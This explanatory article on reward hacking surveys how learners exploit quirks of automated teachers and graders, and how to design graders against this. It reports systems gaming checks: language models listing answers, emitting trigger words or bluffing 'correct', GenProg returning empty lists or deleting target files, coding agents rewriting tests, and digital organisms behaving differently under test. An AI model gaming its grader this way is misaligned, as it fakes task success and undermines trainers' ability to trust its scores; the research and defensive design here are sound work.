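# Learners that exploit the regularities of an automated teacher instead of learning the task

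## How a learner can satisfy its teacher without learning the task

Programs now do much of the teaching in machine learning. A script sets the exercises, a test suite marks the code, a simulated customer answers questions, or a language model grades the essay. This saves money because no person has to look at each attempt. But a program may ask questions in a fixed order, reply in set phrases, or accept certain wrong answers every time. A system that learns these patterns can score well and still fail at the task.

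In one experiment on artificial evolution, neural networks scored well without learning to tell food from poison. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. A program evolved the networks by copying the best performers with small random changes in each generation. Each network had to decide which items to eat. Which items were food and which were poison changed at random between generations, so networks could not inherit the answer and were meant to learn it by tasting items and remembering the results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, reports that some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored which item was in front of them. The experimenters had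 presented food and poison in strict alternation, so these networks could alternate between eating and abstaining by reversing their last outcome. The experimenters solved the problem by putting the items in random order.

In the published design, each season had four items, two of them poisonous, and the network met every item once a day for five days. Two seasons made a year and three years a lifetime, so a network made 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 120 decisions. One of its inputs fired after it ate food, and another after it ate poison. When food and poison strictly alternate, the rule "after a reward, abstain; otherwise, eat" errs at most once, on the opening item, and gets 119 or 120 decisions right. A network with perfect memory that tasted every item once would eat each of the four poisons one time and get 116 right. Selection for a high score therefore favored the rule over learning which items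 were poisonous, and the rule was also much simpler to wire.

If food and poison come up independently at random, the rule is right on 60 of 120 decisions. The published experiment instead shuffled the four items within each day, which gives the rule a small advantage, because after a food item, two of the day's three remaining items are poison. Averaged over the six possible orders of a day, the rule is right on 65 of 120.

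The *learner* is the system being trained or tested; people who train language models also call it the policy. An *automated teacher* is any program that sets tasks, answers the learner or scores its work. For the evolved networks, it was the routine that laid out the items and counted the correct choices. The alternating order was a *quirk*, a regularity of the teacher that lets a learner score points without the skill the task is meant to require. The *teacher's score*, also known as the proxy reward, was the count that decided which networks reproduced. The *reference score*, or gold score, is the best available estimate of true success, and the trainer keeps it out of training. A run with the items in random order could have provided a reference score for the evolved networks.

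Reference scores are seldom that reliable. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), earlier studies had no true reward for each answer and relied on later evaluations, probes, held-out tests or anecdotes to detect learners that gamed their graders. Some studies use a stronger grader's judgments in place of the true reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as its "gold-standard judge", and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the majority vote of a panel of models. In the latter's medical runs with a weak training grader, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that grader newly credited early in training. That share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end, while the training grader's own score showed only improvement.

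### Two rules, one score

The teacher's score could not have revealed the eating trick. Let *f* be the rule of remembering items and *g* the rule of keeping turns. The score is a sum of marks, one for each situation the teacher presents. If *f* and *g* give the same answer in every one of those situations, they get the same marks and therefore the same total, whatever the marking scheme. The rules differ only in situations the teacher never presents, so a training method that uses only the score cannot distinguish between them. The learner usually ends up with whichever rule it finds first.

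The same thing happens when the answers differ but the grading ignores the difference. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that explains which ones run east, such as "a train runs east if it carries a red car." Several models, including GPT-5, sometimes just listed the trains that run east. The checker tested only whether the output labeled each train the model had been shown correctly, so the list scored as well as a rule. Helff and colleagues told the two apart by renaming the trains and checking the same output again. A real rule still labels the renamed trains correctly, but a list fails because it refers to the old names. They also trained two copies of one model, and the gap between the two checks grew only in the copy trained with the original checker.

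Collecting more of the teacher's verdicts does not help detect wrong answers that the teacher accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a grader that accepts every right answer and possibly some wrong ones. It compares a world in which everything the grader accepts is correct with one in which some of it is wrong. Because training uses only the grader's verdicts, the complete training record, including the gradients, has the same distribution in both worlds. An alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both. The proof assumes the monitor knows nothing about the task itself, which is a severe restriction. Anyone who sees a lone bracket marked as the solution to an equation knows that something is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the teacher, as the theorem shows it must.

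*Reward hacking* is the general term for raising the teacher's score without raising true success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts it by what the learner exploits: surface features such as length or flattery, shortcuts that skip the reasoning, blind spots of the grader, and the environment itself, as when a coding agent rewrites its own tests. Learning a quirk is the kind of reward hacking in which the learner exploits regularities of a teacher that still runs as its builder left it. This excludes agents that rewrite their tests, as well as Karl Sims's simulated swimmers, another case from Lehman and colleagues, which twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the physics simulation added up to free propulsion. The border is not sharp, but it helps a builder decide whether to secure the system against tampering or improve the teacher.

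### Where quirks sit

A quirk can sit in what the teacher asks and in what order, in how it replies, or in how it grades.

The alternating food is a quirk in how the teacher poses its questions. Lehman and colleagues also record another, which Charles Ofria ran into. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so his system timed every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating when those inputs appeared, which got them through the test, and replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms still got through by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their replication. He finally solved the problem by tracking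 replication rates along each lineage in the real environment.

Quirks in replies occur wherever the teacher responds to the learner, from the scripted Teacher that Mikolov and colleagues proposed for training a machine through language to today's simulated customers. Suppose a simulated customer says thanks after a right answer and repeats the question after a wrong one. A learner can then try each option until the customer says thanks. Replies can also help a learner exploit a quirk elsewhere. In the food experiment, the flaw was in the order of the items, but the networks used the reward signal to keep track of their place in that order.

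A quirk of grading is a wrong answer that the grader reliably accepts. For example, the program-repair system GenProg passed a test for sorted output by returning an empty list. Most of the recent evidence concerns grading, because language model training now relies heavily on automated graders.

### How a score becomes behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The system does not need to be shown correct answers. The score often comes from a program that compares the final number with an answer key in mathematics, or from a set of tests in programming.

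A widely used method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each, and compares every answer with its own group. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled sixteen per question. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

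Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the grader scores sixteen answers, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one passes, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If twelve pass, each passing answer gets only +0.58. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the prompt. The advantage depends only on the grader's scores, not on whether the answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that the method therefore amplifies wrongly accepted answers along with the right ones.

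When no simple rule can grade an answer, as with an essay or medical advice, trainers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict. Sometimes the judge also gets a reference answer for comparison or a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. In the scheme that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge outputs True or False for a criterion, and the learner receives that criterion's weight as reward if the output is True.

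A grader's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers of a given kind that it accepts as right. This rate can be high for one kind of wrong answer even when the grader is accurate overall. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave judges of mathematics answers strings that contained no solution. One fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of 471 problems, compared with 13% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet the fine-tuned judge scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test, 0.979 against 0.933, so a builder choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the judge that accepted the brace more often.

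### What a quirk needs in order to be learned

Many of a teacher's quirks never show up in a learner's behavior. A learner exploits a quirk only if the quirk is regular, the learner can reach it, and it is easier to find than the skill being taught.

A learner can exploit a teacher's errors only if they are regular. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker that they deliberately corrupted. Random errors mostly slowed training, since nothing the models did could make a mistaken pass more likely. The researchers then made the checker accept any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving early, because the advantages vanish once nearly every output passes. When it was "python",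 the models wrote imitation code and made up its output. Their true accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the clean checker. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Trial and error can only reinforce what a learner already sometimes does, so a flaw in the grader matters only if the learner's answers sometimes trigger it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as the share of the learner's answers that show it multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Their original model rarely produced any of the 14 patterns they tracked, which appeared in only 19 of its 174,760 answers. Control runs without those patterns in the starting training data showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in a preliminary round of training, after which exploitation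 emerged in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it the one with the highest false-positive rate. The figures will not carry over directly to other learners, because this was a small model with planted habits, but the logic should, and a flaw that one learner never finds may be easy for another to exploit.

Whether a learner bluffs depends partly on how hard the skill is. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward *b*, because no test can confirm it. The verdict "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model's counterexample worked, which happened with probability *p*. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff with a certain reward, while an honest attempt earns *p* × *r* on average, so bluffing earns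 more when *b* is larger than *p* × *r*. One of their models found working counterexamples 73.5% of the time at the start, so *r* had to be about 1.36 times *b* for the honest attempt to match the bluff. Across seven conditions, no run in which the honest attempt earned more than the bluff ended in wholesale bluffing. Some runs in which it earned slightly less also avoided that outcome, because training raised *p* soon enough. But when the honest attempt earned three times as much as the bluff, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

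Difficulty has the same effect under an LLM judge. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, all the exploitation occurred on problems the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. On a hard problem, the junk answer is often the only one in its group to pass, and GRPO gives a lone success the largest advantage. A teacher's grading mistakes therefore do more harm when the work is far above the learner's level.

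## Deciding how simple and predictable the teacher should be

Simplicity, determinism and predictability are separate properties of a teacher, but a builder may conflate them when trying to stop learners from exploiting regularities by making the teacher elaborate and hard to predict. A teacher is *simple* if a person can read and understand all its rules. It is *deterministic* if the same answer to the same task always gets the same reply and score. It is *predictable* if the learner can foresee what the teacher will ask or which skills it will grade. An examiner with a fixed answer key and a sealed exam paper is simple and deterministic but not predictable, because the students cannot foresee the questions.

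### The case for a scripted teacher

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed teaching a machine to communicate in a simulated world made entirely of text. A program called the Teacher sets the tasks, gives hints and hands out rewards of 1 or −1. For each task it stores a small set of expected responses and rewards the learner only for an exact match with one of them. The Teacher can answer only a fixed list of requests.

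Mikolov and colleagues defended starting in a scripted world, against a common view in the field that systems trained in artificial worlds never learn to work outside them. They argued that a scripted world lets researchers control how tasks build on one another, make sure that each task has a solution, and define success exactly. Starting with video would make all of this harder, and even simple models would take a long time to train. They accepted that the learner would pick up only a very limited version of language. At this stage it needed to learn how to learn, much as children practice arithmetic on artificial school problems and later use it elsewhere. Human teachers would take over once it had the basics.

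The plan works only if the learner learns a general ability rather than the Teacher's habits. Gupta and Joshi point out that exact text matching may also reject correct answers, such as "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2".

Two years later, *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) turned part of the plan into concrete exercises. In one type of task, the program gives the learner a description of a set of strings, and the learner must say whether a given string belongs to it. The string "ABAB" fits the description "AB", for example, because it consists of repetitions of AB. The tasks within each group come in random order and the letters change each time, so a learner cannot succeed by memorizing answers.

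Other tasks ask the learner to produce a string that matches a description. Baroni and colleagues noticed that the learner could take a shortcut by giving the shortest string that fits, which in the simpler tasks means copying the first capital letters in the description. They proposed blocking this by asking for two distinct strings. The rules were short enough for them to find the problem on paper, before training anything, and the fix left the teacher almost as simple as before.

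### How predictability helps honest learning

A learner that understands how its teacher picks examples can learn more from each one. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, tested this with a teacher that knows the correct parameters of a model and tries to convey them through examples. At each step the teacher looks at 20 random examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the target. An ordinary learner adjusts to that example as if it had arrived by chance. The teacher-aware learner also uses the fact that the teacher passed over the others:

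new parameters = old parameters − η × g(chosen) − 2βη² × [g(chosen) − average g]

Here *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the error on an example grows fastest, and η is the step size. The average covers the available examples, each weighted by how likely the learner thinks the teacher was to pick it. β is how strongly the learner assumes that the teacher picks helpfully. If β is zero, the last term disappears, leaving an ordinary learner.

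On tasks that included regression and image classification, the teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, while the ordinary one had learned only part of the material in most tasks. The teacher-aware learner did better even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had passed over. It also did better with human teachers, who used arrows on a small map to show which squares were good or bad. But the advantage disappeared with a teacher that picked at random. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the learner over-interpreting random picks as deliberate hints.

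When the teacher always picked the least helpful example, an ordinary learner barely improved, but one that expected this behavior, with β at or below zero, still learned effectively. The benefit therefore comes from modeling the teacher accurately, whether or not the teacher is helpful.

People show the same pattern. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to locate a hidden rectangle from labeled points. They did better when a teacher had chosen the points, typically near the corners, but worse when the experimenters told them that the same points were random. In their own study, Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people to teach text patterns, such as a five-digit zip code, by writing examples. They then compared two programs that had to identify the right pattern among three candidates. In one favorable setting, the program that assumed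 a helpful teacher reached an accuracy of 0.8, against 0.25 for the program that did not. They suspect that a mislabeled example would do more harm to a learner that expects every example to be helpful.

These learners exploit a regularity of their teacher, but it leads them to the right parameters or pattern, which stay right when the teacher is gone. The evolved networks that alternated between eating and abstaining also exploited a regularity, but what they learned was useless once the order changed. A builder can therefore keep the choice of helpful examples predictable and still randomize anything that would let a learner succeed without learning the task.

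### Variation that exists only in the teacher

Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the CommAI environment can vary in ways the real world does not. For example, a learner might follow written driving directions in a simulated car. The teacher usually gives normal directions, but sometimes it assumes a non-Euclidean geometry and says to drive until two parallel streets meet. An optimal learner would spend time working out which geometry currently applies, and that time would be wasted on real roads.

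Hansen argues that a learner that first studies many teachers, then decides how much checking is worthwhile, can still exploit regularities across those teachers. If the teachers' beliefs about geometry change with the day of the week, an optimal learner has to keep track of the day, and it will carry a spurious correlation into the real world.

This thought experiment has no data behind it, but it exposes a weakness in the idea that more variation is always safer. The objection applies even more to an elaborate teacher with many invented moods than to a plain script. For each thing that varies, a builder can ask whether it will also vary in use. Names, numbers and wording usually will. The learner spends effort handling any variation that won't occur in use, and if that variation follows a visible cue, the learner may come to rely on the cue.

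In 2017, the General AI Challenge tested the CommAI design in practice. GoodAI, a research company in Prague, offered prizes for programs that use old skills to learn new ones faster. It published a set of training tasks built on the CommAI environment and tested the entries on a secret set. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues explain in *General AI Challenge Round One* (2017) that tasks from the training curriculum could not show whether the ability to learn had generalized, so the evaluation needed a different curriculum.

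Their rules for passing also guarded against luck. To solve one instance of a task, an agent had to collect a required number of rewards with no penalty in between. To pass the task, it had to solve several instances in a row, each within a time limit. If an instance required ten correct true-or-false answers in a row, a guesser would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting any given ten right. The time limit matters as much as the streak, because a guesser with unlimited time would get ten in a row after 2,046 answers on average.

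According to Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, the contest drew more than 500 registrations from 56 countries and received 13 submissions. Eight were working agents. GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the contest's results page, reports that none of them completed the evaluation curriculum and that the best came close to solving 25% of the tasks. The organizers had modified and extended the public tasks and added a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions. These changes also made the evaluation much harder.

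The result is weak evidence for or against quirk learning, because a low score on changed tasks points to it only if the same learner does well on the original tasks. Here, difficulty alone could explain the failures. Some agents used up their full 24 hours of computing time on the first task. GoodAI afterwards published only the evaluation tasks that agents had solved and kept the rest secret for another round, since a secret test stops being useful once contestants can train on it.

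### Announcing the test or drawing it at random

Economists have studied a similar choice in schools and workplaces, where people also respond to what the test rewards. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the field their exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that the best policy depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. When learning is hard for the students, announcing exactly what the test requires works better. Lazear compares this to deterring speeding. If the police announce which roads they patrol, drivers slow down at least on those roads, whereas a few secret patrols spread over many roads may slow down nobody.

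Suppose a course has ten skills and the test covers three. The student earns 10 points for each tested skill they have learned, and learning a skill takes a fixed amount of effort, measured in the same points.

- If the teacher announces the three skills, each is worth 10 points to learn and the other seven are worth nothing. A student learns the three as long as a skill costs less than 10.
- If the teacher draws the three at random after the student has prepared, each of the ten skills has a 30% chance of being on the test and is worth 3 points on average. A student learns all ten if a skill costs less than 3, and none if it costs more.

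At a cost of 2 per skill, the learner acquires ten skills under the random test and three under the announced test. At a cost of 5, the learner acquires none under the random test and still acquires three under the announced test. For the random test to motivate learning at that cost, the teacher would have to test more than five skills or award more than 16.7 points for each. Either change would add to the teacher's cost of monitoring.

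A machine learner does not decide whether to study, but a limited training budget has a similar effect. Suppose the learner gets 3,000 graded attempts. A teacher that always tests the same three skills gives each 1,000 attempts, while one that picks at random from ten skills gives each about 300. If a skill takes 200 attempts to learn, the learner acquires all ten skills from the random teacher and three from the fixed one. If a skill takes 500, it acquires none from the random teacher and still three from the fixed one. This assumes that practice on one skill does not help with another. When the budget is too small for all ten, a builder can teach a few skills at a time and add more later.

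Uncertainty can also discourage gaming through the fear of losing out. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer wants both done but does not know which is easier. A worker who knows the pay rates in advance concentrates too much on the easier task. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two pay formulas, one favoring each task.

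For example, one formula might pay 8 per unit of effort on task A and 2 on task B, and the other might reverse the rates. Ten units of effort on A earn either 80 or 20, while five on each task earn 50 for certain, so a worker who dislikes risk leans toward the even split. A worker who cares only about average pay values both plans at 50, and so still favors the easier task.

The employer also has to pay the worker more to accept the added risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that for any opaque contract, some transparent contract does better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to bring about effort on both tasks, or if the employer does not need the efforts to be balanced. They also identify conditions in which the opaque scheme does better than every transparent one, for instance when the worker only slightly prefers one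 task.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, so a trained model resembles the worker who ignores risk. Hiding which of two graders will score an answer will not by itself push such a model toward balanced skills. The random test in the ten-skill example works instead because it attaches some reward to every skill and the student can learn them all.

Keeping a grader's rule secret also becomes less effective during training. A student usually takes an exam once, but a language model may be scored by the same grader many thousands of times and can discover a fixed rule by trial and error. Repetition doesn't make fresh random draws predictable, so some video-game benchmarks use "sticky actions", which repeat the learner's previous move at random.

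### Random and systematic grading errors

Deterministic grading has an awkward side effect, because a grader that makes a mistake once will make it again. To see why this matters, suppose first that errors are random and depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Let *p* be the learner's accuracy, *a* the false-positive rate, and *b* the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the grader rejects. Right answers then pass with probability 1 − *b* and wrong ones with probability *a*, so

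expected reward = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7*p*. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then raises the reward from 0.41 to 0.76. Higher accuracy earns more reward whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the score doesn't measure accuracy. If it is above 1, wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

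Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning to GRPO. They write *J* for 1 − *a* − *b* and derive how the share *w* of wrong answers changes during training in an idealized model:

rate of change of *w* = −η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. In this model, noise changes the speed of learning but not its final result. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python with deliberately noisy rewards, it improved when *J* was positive and got worse when *J* was negative.

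Now suppose that one kind of wrong answer passes with probability *s* on every problem. A learner that always gives this answer earns *s* on average, however little it knows. The trick pays better than honest work whenever

*s* > *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

With the numbers above, a trick that passes 90% of the time earns as much as perfect accuracy. If *s* is any larger, the trick earns more than perfect accuracy.

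If a learner initially uses the trick in one of every 1,000 wrong answers, the trick adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average false-positive rate. As training makes the trick more common, the rate climbs toward *s*. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and improvement stalled.

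They also found that a grader with fewer errors can do more damage. Accuracy plateaued when the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, but could collapse when its errors favored one side, even though it then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. This is probably because a learner with imprecise arithmetic does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only if the range is symmetric.

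Adding random noise to the grader's verdicts does not remove a trick. If the grader flips every verdict with probability *e*, an answer that passed with probability *x* now passes with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*. As long as *e* is below one half, answers that passed more often before the noise still pass more often after it. To weaken a trick, the builder has to lower its pass rate by more than the pass rate of right answers, which requires knowing something about the trick.

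Other systematic errors are less dangerous, because the learner cannot exploit them. A wrong entry in an answer key repeats every time the problem comes up, but the learner can't use it on other problems. Gupta and Joshi report a study that replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

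A learner can often work around systematic false negatives, the typical error of rule-based math checkers. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers written in a certain format, their models dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi note that models switched to Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English.

### How much noise training can absorb

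Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random errors in test results affect the training of Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would flip every test result for the whole group of attempts. They scored the model on 90 other problems with the real tests.

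Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 in two late evaluations. It stayed within one percentage point of that at flip rates of up to 20%, lost about two points at 30%, and did much worse at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and a loss of 2.9 points at a flip rate of 20% is still consistent with the data. The pattern still fits the formula. A flip reverses every advantage in the group, so with flip probability *f* the average advantage is the clean one multiplied by (1 − 2*f*), a factor that stays positive until *f* reaches one half. Some of the improvement may have come from formatting, because the noise never affected the penalty for leaving out a code block.

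The grouping of errors also mattered. At a flip rate of 10%, the model's best scores were 0.891 and 0.893 when errors affected all attempts in a group alike, but 0.854 and 0.864 when they affected attempts separately. Separate errors distort GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group. Three of these four conditions had only two runs each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the real tests with LLM judges, which had to predict whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it trained on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one also approved more failures. With only one run per judge, the experiment cannot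 show which errors lowered the model's performance. Still, a learner that exploits the judge's systematic errors would be expected to earn rising scores from the judge while its reference score fell, and random noise would not produce that pattern. The title's claim is therefore safest for random errors, and Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

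Even for random errors, the formula gives only the direction of learning under ideal conditions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. In another set of experiments, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the original model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The type of error also matters. At *J* = 0.3, a code model trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 16.0 for mostly false negatives and 20.8 with clean rewards.

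For most builders, this evidence favors a teacher with simple rules, repeatable grading, and an unpredictable choice of tasks. A narrow, announced set of tasks makes sense when each skill takes a lot of training to learn and the amount of training is limited.

| Property | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | People can read the rules, spot shortcuts before training and make sure every task has a solution. | The learner sees a narrow version of the real task, and exact matching rejects right answers in unexpected forms. |
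| Determinism | Scores are repeatable, and an auditor can reproduce each error. | A wrong answer that passes once passes every time, so the learner can collect the reward on many problems. |
| Predictability | A learner can draw more from well-chosen examples, and a small budget goes to a few skills. | The learner may neglect untested skills or follow the order of the tasks instead of their content. |

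## Writing rule-based graders

A rule-based grader, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for arithmetic, accepts or rejects answers by fixed rules, without a model's judgment. Because such a grader repeats its mistakes, a builder should look for them before training starts. To do this, the builder states in words what makes an output right, writes a check for it, and then searches for wrong outputs that the check accepts. The search is easy to forget because a check that accepts the right answer already seems to work.

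### A test for a sorting program

GenProg, a program-repair system, evolves changed versions of a faulty program, and versions that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. According to Lehman and colleagues, an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs used a buggy sorting program and tests that checked only whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg's repair returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. People write such tests with human programmers in mind, and a programmer would be very unlikely to fix a sorting routine by returning nothing.

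Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2, 1, so the correct output is 1, 1, 2, 3. Each row of this table adds one check and gives a wrong output that would still pass.

| Check added | Wrong output it rejects | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are in order. | 3, 1, 2, 1 | the empty list |
| The output is as long as the input. | the empty list | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input. | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
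| Every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |

The last check makes the two before it unnecessary. The original test failed because it checked only the output. Sorting relates the output to the input, so a grader that ignores the input cannot detect whether a program has processed it.

Even with all four checks, a program can pass without sorting anything. It can store the answers to known test inputs, so the grader should generate new inputs for each run. It can also empty the input list and return an empty list, which matches if the grader compares it with the emptied input. To prevent this, the grader should copy the input before the program runs and compare the output with the copy.

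GenProg also exploited flaws in how its tests were run and scored. In one set of experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched targets stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the target files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time. A grader can prevent both exploits by keeping its targets where programs cannot change or delete them, giving no credit when a target file is missing, and limiting elapsed time as well as processor time.

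### Right answers that the rules reject

Sorting is easy to grade because the right output has only one form. A mathematical answer can be written in many forms, so a grader strict enough to reject wrong answers may also reject right ones.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers. They collected a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label each answer as right or wrong. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. The share of right answers that a grader accepts is its *recall*, which equals one minus its false-negative rate.

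Many of the rejected answers differ from the stored one only in notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rejected −4*in* because the stored answer was −4*ni*, with the imaginary unit in a different typeface. In another case, the stored answer began with the words "The generating function is" and used a different letter for the index. Huang and colleagues also cite differences in units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

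Recall also falls as the learner improves. Strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complicated and can take more forms. One of the checkers accepted 92% of right answers from two models that reason at length, a lower share than it accepted from weaker models. On a set of general science questions, it accepted only 47%. A grader that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more right answers later on.

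Suppose twelve of sixteen answers to a problem are right, but the checker accepts the notation of only one. GRPO then discourages the other eleven right answers as much as the four wrong ones. This does little harm if the learner can adopt the accepted notation everywhere. But if the checker accepts none of the right answers, the learner learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely on problems with complicated answers, and those may be the problems a strong learner needs most.

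Grading by rules alone moderately reduced the gains from training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, which initially averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. With rules alone as the grader, it reached 55.0, a gain of 14 points. When a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected, the trained model reached 57.3, a gain of 16.3 points. More training did not close the gap, and on the science questions it widened to 3.6 points. Rechecking lengthened training by about a quarter, and it can open new loopholes, since learners fooled a rechecker that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job.

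The near-perfect record on accepted answers does not hold for every kind of answer either. Aggarwal and colleagues studied more complicated answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. They looked at cases where math-verify, one of the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether an answer was correct. Human annotators settled 168 of these cases and found that o3 was right in 158 (94%) and math-verify in the other ten. They judged 93 of the 168 answers to be wrong, so math-verify must have wrongly accepted at least 83. The researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so these figures don't show how often such errors occur. Still, a builder who moves to more complicated answers has to measure false positives again.

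Multiple-choice questions would avoid all these notation problems, but the options give the learner hints. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1 to 62.9 and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3 to 55.6. Some drop is expected, because producing an answer is harder than picking one. In one example, though, Qwen3-235B had worked backward from the options to find the answer, and it made false assumptions once they were gone. It is safer to keep the questions open-ended and specify the units, variable names and form of the answer. A person should also read a sample of the rejected answers, because false negatives can only be found there.

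### Overfitting to the checks

Users often give models constraints that a short program can verify, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear three times. IFEval, the most popular benchmark for following such constraints, uses 25 templates for them. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to this small set. Their new benchmark, IFBench, has 58 other constraints, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

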